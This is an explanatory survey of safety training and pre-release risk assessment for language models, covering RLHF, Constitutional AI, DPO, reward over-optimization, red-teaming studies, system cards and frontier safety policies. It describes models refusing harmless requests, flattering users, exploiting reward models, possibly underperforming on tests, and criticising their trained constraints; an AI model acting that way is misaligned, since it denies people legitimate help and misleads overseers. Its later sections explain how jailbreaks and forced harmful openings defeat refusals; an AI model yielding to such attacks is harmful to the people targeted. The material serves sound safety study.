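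Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to a request for help with a bank robbery is also the most harmful. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which answer was less harmful, and one trained only on the harmlessness data did much worse than chance at predicting which was more helpful.

A reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could learn both, and larger models did so more easily. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply a different standard to each.

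The chatbots trained against these reward models refused too many requests at first. Some early versions responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy. A reply like "I can't answer that" scores very well on harmlessness and is easy to learn, because the model only has to recognise the request as harmful, while helpful answers take much more skill. The training had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to improve.

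Anthropic's data collection method made this worse. Workers always continued with the more harmful answer, so conversations became more harmful and the data contained few examples of a good reply to someone who persisted with a harmful request. The reward model learned what to avoid but very little about what to do instead. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. They also recommended that workers choose the best answer in future, so that models could learn to explain an objection or talk a user out of a plan.

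After RLHF, small models did worse on standard language tests than before, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well or better.

### Attacks on four kinds of model

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) tested how well such models withstand people who want harmful answers. In the study, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks. They held open-ended conversations without knowing which model they were attacking, then rated their own success from 0 to 4. A reward model also scored each conversation for harmlessness, based on the worst answer in it. The researchers compared four kinds of model, each in three sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

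| Model | How it works | Harmlessness score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Pretrained model with one example conversation in its prompt | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | The same, with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | No clear change with size, and little better than the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks the least harmful | High at every size |
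| RLHF | The model trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly | Rises with size, and equals rejection sampling at 52 billion parameters |

The result for the prompted model was surprising because the same kind of prompt had reduced toxicity in earlier tests. Those tests used fixed inputs, which can't adapt to the model as people can.

The result for RLHF is weaker than it looks because Ganguli and colleagues judged the RLHF models by the same kind of reward model score that the models had been trained to maximise. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size. RLHF probably made the largest model harder to attack, but the estimate of how much harder depends on the measure used.

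Rejection sampling was the hardest to attack by either measure, but its answers tended to be harmless because they were evasive. It also has to generate 16 answers for each one it gives, whereas RLHF does the extra computation once, in training.

People often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. When three reviewers and the original attacker rated the same conversations, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. This disagreement adds uncertainty to comparisons between attack success rates and to reward models trained on the same kind of judgment.

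### Written principles and AI judges

Anthropic's next method addressed both the evasive answers and the cost of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgments about harm with those of a language model applying a list of 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. People still judged helpfulness.

The first half of the method produces examples to imitate:

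1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, and usually gives one.
2. The researchers ask the model to criticise its answer according to one principle, chosen at random.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer in the light of the criticism.
4. They repeat the criticism and the rewriting with other principles, four rounds in all.
5. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

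In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The criticism is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The rewritten answer advises against getting into the wifi for those reasons. The researchers ran the procedure on 182,831 provocative prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later revisions made smaller improvements. Using more principles did not improve the harmlessness score. The criticism step helped small models but made little difference to large ones, and the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. The researchers kept the step partly because it gives some insight into how the model arrived at its revision.

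The second half works like RLHF, except that another model, rather than people, compares the answers to provocative prompts. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. The other model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is better under a principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Its probabilities for the two options become the label, which therefore records how close the comparison was. Anthropic mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then used that reward model for reinforcement learning.

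Crowdworkers compared the finished chatbots in new conversations and judged the models trained on AI preferences significantly more harmless, at any given level of helpfulness, than the models trained on human preferences about harm. The constitutional models were also almost never evasive. The first half of the method alone produced a model more harmless than a purely helpful one but less harmless than a model trained on human labels for both aims.

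The comparison was slightly biased towards the new method. The older human labels came from workers who had chosen the more harmful of two answers, which rewarded evasion. For the new test, Anthropic told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Part of the improvement therefore came from a better description of what Anthropic wanted, and human labellers with better instructions might have achieved some of it too.

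A written principle is much easier to change than a large set of labels. Some constitutional models were trained for too long and became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated answers, and behaviour seemed to improve. With human labels, they would have had to instruct the workers again and collect new comparisons. The principles are also short enough for outsiders to read and criticise, unlike tens of thousands of separate judgments. Anthropic's researchers had chosen the 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and said a wider group of people should develop later versions.

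### Preferences without a reward model

RLHF is often unstable, and it requires a developer to train several models and generate new text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can instead train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows from the RLHF objective in four steps.

1. For any reward r, the model that best balances reward against the penalty has a known form. It gives each answer the probability p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). The exponential raises the probability of high-reward answers, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
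2. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the model: r(x, y) = β log[p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
3. Z(x) is far too expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model's loss depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) therefore cancels.
4. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives −log σ(β log[p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]).

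This loss contains only the probabilities that the chatbot and its starting version give to the two answers, which are easy to compute. Before training, the two versions are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. To match the earlier example, with a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20, the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's would have to increase by a factor of about 3.3 million. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so over 100 tokens a relative gain of 16% per token would be enough.

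Training changes the model most on pairs that it ranks wrongly. In a simpler version without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

The experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's best result. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which were not in the fine-tuning data for either method, DPO's summaries won 36% of comparisons with human-written ones and PPO's won 26%.

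These results concern the quality of summaries, the sentiment of film reviews and the helpfulness of dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, but they did not measure how often the trained model refused harmful requests. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, but it depends just as much on what the comparisons contain.

### What raters reward

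A comparison records which answer a rater liked better, and people can like an answer for bad reasons. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet Bai and colleagues found that the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Medical and legal claims take much longer to check than links, so raters probably miss many more errors in them.

Reward models learn such preferences. In one test, Anthropic's reward models scored two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was fluent, detailed and subtly wrong. The wrong answer got a much higher score, which shows that polish can outweigh accuracy, although people had written both answers, so they differed from the models' training text.

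The instructions given to raters also affect what a model learns. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model learned this excessive caution because they had told labellers to reward humility. AI judges have biases too. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, until the prompt also asked it to consider conciseness. The best-known case of a model pleasing its raters is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users.

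Raters may be unable to judge answers on dangerous topics. Ganguli and colleagues point out that someone without knowledge of weapons or chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making a bomb would work. A crowdworker may therefore give the same label to a real hazard and to confident nonsense, and a model trained on such labels can't learn the difference.

There is also no single set of preferences to learn. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where random choices would give 50%. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Usually only one of them judged each comparison, so if that person had an unusual view of what was offensive, no other label corrected it.

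### Reward over-optimization

A reward model only approximates its training labels, even if those labels are perfect. Reinforcement learning searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, and some of them score highly because of the reward model's errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which higher scores from the reward model come with lower true reward.

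Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, optimised chatbots against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

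The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The score returns to its starting level at log d = a/b, which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. A developer who continues to that point has lost everything that the training gained, and the reward model's own score gives no warning.

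Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. Larger chatbots did not over-optimise more than smaller ones.

In these experiments, the penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. It limited the damage but did not produce a better chatbot at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Anthropic's helpful and harmless training used a very small penalty, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

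They found the same problem with real human labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised chatbots against one of them. The two reward models gave the chatbots similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. The test probably understates the problem, because the two reward models learned from similar data and may share errors.

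Anthropic used the remedy that the Pong experiment had suggested. About once a week, it had crowdworkers compare answers from its newest chatbots, then retrained the reward model and the chatbot on the results. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the chatbot whose training included these new comparisons.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

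In safety training, over-optimization often looks like excessive caution. The early Anthropic chatbots learned to recommend therapy, and the constitutional models learned to give stock reassurances, because these responses scored well on harmful prompts. Both kinds of model then used them far too often.

### Cases nobody labelled

InstructGPT generalised well to some kinds of prompt that were rare in its training data, but not to others. It could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about program code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and very little involved code. It did badly on questions with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it gave several possible reasons. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of such questions in the training data.

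Gaps in safety data are more serious, because attackers look for them. The models that Ganguli and colleagues tested could write code, but none of the 38,961 attacks asked for malicious code. In their own informal testing, the researchers also found a kind of role-play attack that was missing from the data they released. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, so the data mostly reflects what those people thought to try.

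One possible response is to detect unfamiliar requests without knowing in advance what they will be. Bai and colleagues recorded a model's internal signals on ordinary requests for help and measured how far the signals for each new request fell from that pattern. When they compared a harmful request with an ordinary one, the harmful one fell further from the pattern about 85% of the time, although the method had used no harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, the figure rose to 94%. The method can still flag unusual requests that are harmless and miss harmful ones that look ordinary.

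### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The basic procedure is still recognisable. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard method as training a reward model on pairs of answers and then optimising the chatbot with PPO, DPO or a newer algorithm, GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt relative to one another. DPO actually skips the reward model. The paper lists familiar problems: reward models give nearly the same score to answers that differ in subtle ways, chatbots exploit the reward models' blind spots, and optimising too much for a narrow signal damages general abilities. Another criticism in the paper is that one fixed reward model is used for prompts as different as creative writing, factual questions and safety.

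The most visible change has been in the role of written rules. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, underwent "substantial post-training" (training after pretraining) to make it a useful assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its deliberative alignment method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and its safe completions method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within those rules.

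A statement of aims does not measure how well a model meets them, and a model can dispute the rules it was trained on. Claude's constitution includes hard constraints, which the model must follow even when it considers them unethical. Anthropic reports in the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model was its first to criticise that requirement.

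## Risk assessment before release, 2019 to 2024

In February 2019, OpenAI made one of the first public decisions about whether to release a model. The model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and had been trained only to predict text, not to refuse requests. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI instead released a version about a twelfth of the size.

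### Staged release

OpenAI published GPT-2 one version at a time, a method it called staged release. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The intervals gave OpenAI time to study each version before releasing a more capable one, and gave everyone else time to get used to convincing machine-written text.

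Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill, programmers who could build tools for spam, and well-resourced groups such as those backed by states. The researchers found no significant attempts to misuse GPT-2 on public forums, only some discussion of it by people who showed little technical understanding. This is reasonable evidence about the two lower tiers, but state-backed groups are much harder to observe, and the researchers acknowledged they could not rule out misuse by such groups.

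Outside partners also tested GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and went ahead with the release.

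Staged release can only delay access to a model, and others can shorten the delay. Before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, students at Brown University published a similar model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). EFF, a digital-rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2, but warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

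### Model cards

At about the same time, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper from researchers at Google, proposed that every released model come with a "model card", a standard report of its test results in one or two pages. Some commercial face-recognition systems were already in use when they were found to make far more errors on darker-skinned women.

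A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors (such as groups of people or lighting conditions), metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues asked for results on each group of people and on combinations of groups, because a model can do well on average for women and for Black people while failing Black women.

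OpenAI published a card for GPT-2 based on this proposal. Four years later, its card for GPT-4 was about 30 pages long. OpenAI called it a system card because it also covered the usage rules and monitoring around the model.

### GPT-4 as a worked case

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, is probably the first detailed account of fine-tuning, risk assessment and filtering applied together to one frontier model. OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. They tested an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and later versions with safeguards still in development.

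The early version could produce hate speech, advice on self-harm and help with finding illegal goods. The experts also found more specialised problems:

- On weapons, GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI judged this most useful to people without scientific training. But many answers were vague, impractical or wrong, especially the longer ones.
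- One expert connected GPT-4 to tools for searching scientific papers and chemical catalogues. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar chemicals that were for sale. The same approach could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.
- On cyberattacks, it could explain flaws in short programs and draft phishing emails, but was poor at turning flaws into working attacks.
- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without help. The versions it tested could not.

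OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, much as it had done for InstructGPT. The model remained unreliable where the instructions to labellers had been vague, and the early version also refused some harmless requests. OpenAI therefore added rule-based reward models. Each is a copy of GPT-4 that reads an answer and a written rubric, then classifies the answer as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a harmless non-refusal. Unlike a comparison between two answers, this method can label both as harmful. GPT-4 earned extra reward for refusing requests that OpenAI had identified as harmful and for answering ones it had identified as safe. To make the safe requests difficult, OpenAI had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones with almost the same wording.

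Before training, OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to remove some erotic text from GPT-4's pretraining data. After release, it used other classifiers to look for violations of its usage policies, and staff reviewed the results. OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly broke the rules. It also used GPT-4 to build new classifiers, by finding ambiguities in the definitions of harmful content and labelling examples.

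OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It handled sensitive requests, such as medical questions, according to policy 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The 82% is a relative figure, so it could mean a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%. GPT-4 was also more capable than GPT-3.5, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the safeguards. Comparing the launch version of GPT-4 with the early version would come closer. OpenAI illustrated that change with pairs of answers that it described as cherry-picked. In most of them, the early version complies with a harmful request and the launch version refuses, but these examples don't measure how often this happened. In one pair, even the launch version writes a hostile sentence about Jews for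 a user who wanted wording that Twitter would not remove.

### The steps of an assessment

GPT-4's testers partly worked out their method as they went. Later guidance from governments and industry made the process more regular. In outline, it has six steps:

1. **Name the harms.** The Frontier Model Forum recommends special procedures for harms that are severe, plausible, and fast or irreversible, and that the model would make more likely than existing tools do.
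2. **Describe who could cause them, and how.** Analysts start from a catastrophe and work back, or start from the model's abilities and work forward. They end with a scenario, such as a small group with little training trying to make a known chemical weapon, and the tasks at which that group would need help.
3. **Measure ability with safeguards off.** Testers find out how much the model could help with those tasks if it never refused.
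4. **Measure the safeguards under attack.** Testers try to get harmful answers from the version that users will receive.
5. **Judge the residual risk.** The developer weighs the model's ability, the strength of its safeguards and how well society could cope with an attack.
6. **Decide.** The developer can release the model, restrict access to it, strengthen the safeguards and test again, or stop.

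Ability tests vary greatly in the effort they require. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds. The easiest to run compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck test checks for one skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long sequence of steps, with and without the model. This gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow and needs many participants.

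To judge residual risk, a developer needs a baseline, which can be the tools available at a fixed date or those available now, including competitors' models. A fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others release similar models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over what was already available, each might look acceptable, but together they would raise it by 63%.

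### Ability and refusal

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what an attacker could get from it by stealing the weights, training away the refusals or finding a jailbreak. Testing it with safeguards on shows how hard it is to get harmful help from the released product. A model that has learned to refuse can reject every request for a weapon design, whether or not it could produce a working one. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains what each combination of results implies.

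| Dangerous ability with safeguards off | Refusals with safeguards on | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | Strong | Probably safe to release, even with public weights |
| Not found | Weak | May be safe to release, but a more capable successor needs better safeguards |
| Found | Strong | May be safe as a hosted service with restrictions, if the company protects the weights |
| Found | Weak | Not safe to release in any form until safeguards improve |

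Confusing the two tests can make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions on a test of weapons knowledge but refuses to answer half of them at random. It will score 40%, and a developer who takes that score as a measure of ability will underestimate it by half. The Forum therefore advises testers to check whether a low score is due to refusals or deliberate underperformance.

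Both tests also tend to understate the danger. Testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring out a model's full ability, and they can't try every attack on its safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' reports and found that few covered tests both with and without safeguards. Google reported tests of dangerous abilities in Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons-related tests but did not state how often they refused. Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused some requests in a test of cyberattacks. OpenAI's report on o1 did better, giving results for weapons-related tasks with and without safeguards.

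### The 2024 trial on biological threats

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a human trial that tested whether GPT-4 gave people better access to dangerous biological information than the internet already did. OpenAI hoped to develop a "tripwire", a test whose result would signal a need for caution and further study.

The participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Among the participants with GPT-4, the experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, and the students used the standard version.

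Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity company, wrote five tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. The tasks concerned different agents so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan. Each participant did all five tasks in random order, usually spending 20 to 30 minutes on each.

An expert from Gryphon scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores. OpenAI also measured the time taken and asked participants to rate the difficulty of each task.

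With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. GPT-4 made no clear difference to innovation, time or perceived difficulty.

None of the gains was statistically significant. OpenAI tested each measure, task and group separately, then applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes every test stricter as the number of tests grows. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 tests at the usual 5% level would produce 2.5 false positives on average. The correction lowers the level for each test to 0.1% to prevent this.

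The correction also makes real effects easier to miss. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, the effect must be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without the correction. Standard significance tests mainly limit false alarms, but missing a real effect may be much worse when testing whether a model is dangerous.

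OpenAI also counted the people who scored at least 8 for accuracy. The number was higher with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant. Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because nobody had established how large a gain would be dangerous.

The experts' and students' results can't fairly be compared. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 included a refusal or technical error, against about 1% of the experts', and students spent some of their time trying to get around the safeguards. The students' result, unlike the experts', therefore reflects the model's refusals as well as its ability. The trial didn't show how much an unrestricted GPT-4 would have helped novices, who are central to many of the scenarios that worry developers.

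Participants worked alone for at most five hours, and GPT-4 could not browse the web or use other tools, so a real group of attackers might get more out of the model. However, the trial tested only access to information. Participants found dangerous material online more easily than OpenAI had expected, which suggests that laboratory skills and equipment are the greater obstacle. The result also applies only to GPT-4. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025, OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach its high-risk class for biology.

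### From practice to promise

While OpenAI was testing GPT-4, no outside body had asked companies to follow a common procedure. That began to change in July 2023, when leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), published in October before the summit at Bletchley Park, listed nine processes and identified six that many companies had committed to in July:

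- testing models, including by red teaming
- sharing information about them
- protecting their weights
- letting outsiders report faults
- marking AI-generated material
- researching the risks of AI.

The UK government added measures to prevent and monitor misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling". The last of these meant setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to safeguards for each one, assessing the risk that remained, and being ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place. The government offered the list as a set of options and did not require any company to adopt it.

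Some companies were already writing thresholds into their own policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had introduced the idea earlier in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework late that year. A company can make such conditional promises before anyone knows whether or when a model will reach a threshold.

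At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found 12 published policies and compared them.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
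| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

The most common threats in these policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. The least common element is a commitment to bring out a model's full ability during testing. It is important despite being rare, because a threshold works only if testing can detect that a model has crossed it. The policies of xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, have thresholds but lack this commitment.

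The table records whether a policy includes an element, not how demanding that element is. The policies' wording also leaves much to each company's judgment. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By then, the European Union and California had begun to turn parts of these promises into formal rules.

### What outside testers could check

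The companies that make these promises also do most of the testing. A Frontier Model Forum report on outside assessment (2025) describes internal teams as responsible for assessing both abilities and safeguards, with outside testers in a supporting role. A company that wants to sell a model therefore designs the tests, evaluates the results and decides what counts as passing.

This arrangement is practical because developers know their models best and a version without safeguards is too dangerous to hand out widely. Outside experts can make the results more trustworthy, as Gryphon's blind scoring did in the biological trial, but they can check only what the developer lets them see.

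ARC tested several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, which might have helped it with ARC's tasks. OpenAI accepted that a reliable judgment would need tests of the final model and fine-tuning by ARC. The finding that GPT-4 could not copy itself unaided was therefore preliminary when the model went on sale.

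Outside testers still had limited access to models in 2024. METR and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested leading models, but Bowen and colleagues found that outside testers worked mainly on versions with safeguards on. Testers could measure how well those safeguards held, but had much less opportunity to verify a company's claim that the underlying model lacked dangerous abilities.

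People outside AI companies depend on what the companies publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. All three had gaps, particularly in providing examples of test material and listing the conditions under which testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. Without knowing those conditions, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

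Outside testers may also hesitate to publish bad results if the developer controls their access to the next model. To prevent this, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access.

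## Why trained refusals gave way and how they were repaired, from 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered far fewer disallowed requests than GPT-3.5. By July, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had shown that GPT-4's refusals often failed when a request was not worded plainly.

They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 349 harmful requests. Of these, 32 came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, which had already informed the models' safety training. GPT-4 wrote the other 317, which they selected because both GPT-4 and Claude refused them without a jailbreak. The researchers' jailbreaks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the red teaming. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate, so the figure doesn't measure how much damage the answers could do.

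### Two causes of failure

Wei and colleagues trace these failures to two weaknesses in training, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these objectives can compete. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction or producing text that pretraining made very unlikely. Earlier training penalised both, so the model may answer instead. To test this explanation, the researchers reversed the added instructions in one jailbreak to encourage refusal, and the altered version got no harmful answers.

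Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. InstructGPT followed instructions in languages that were rare in its fine-tuning data, which was useful, but refusals may not carry over as far.

Making models larger solves neither problem. A larger model trained for the same aims has the same conflict between them, and it has more abilities for safety training to cover. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to filters too, since a small filter may fail to interpret a request that a large chatbot can follow. The coverage problem has persisted. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines how defences that hold against several kinds of attack separately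 can fail when those attacks are combined.

### Refusals a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined how safety training had changed two small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

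The researchers then tested the pretrained versions of both models, which had no safety training. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models learn in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore achieve a low harmful-response rate just by changing how answers begin.

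Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its pretrained version, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The two versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of each answer and similar probabilities to the rest.

The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two factors:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token).

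Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0005 but doesn't change the probability of the rest given that token. The harmful answer becomes a thousand times less likely. But if an attack makes the model produce the first token, the rest is as likely as it was before safety training.

Ordinary training data does little to prevent this. People who write example refusals don't start a harmful answer and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

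As a repair, Qi and colleagues constructed training examples from 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the examples, the refusal came at once. In the other half, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on these examples together with ordinary instructions, then attacked it again.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Success before | Success after |
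|---|---|---|
| Answer already has 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already has 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request (two test sets) | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Answers sampled under varied settings (two test sets) | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

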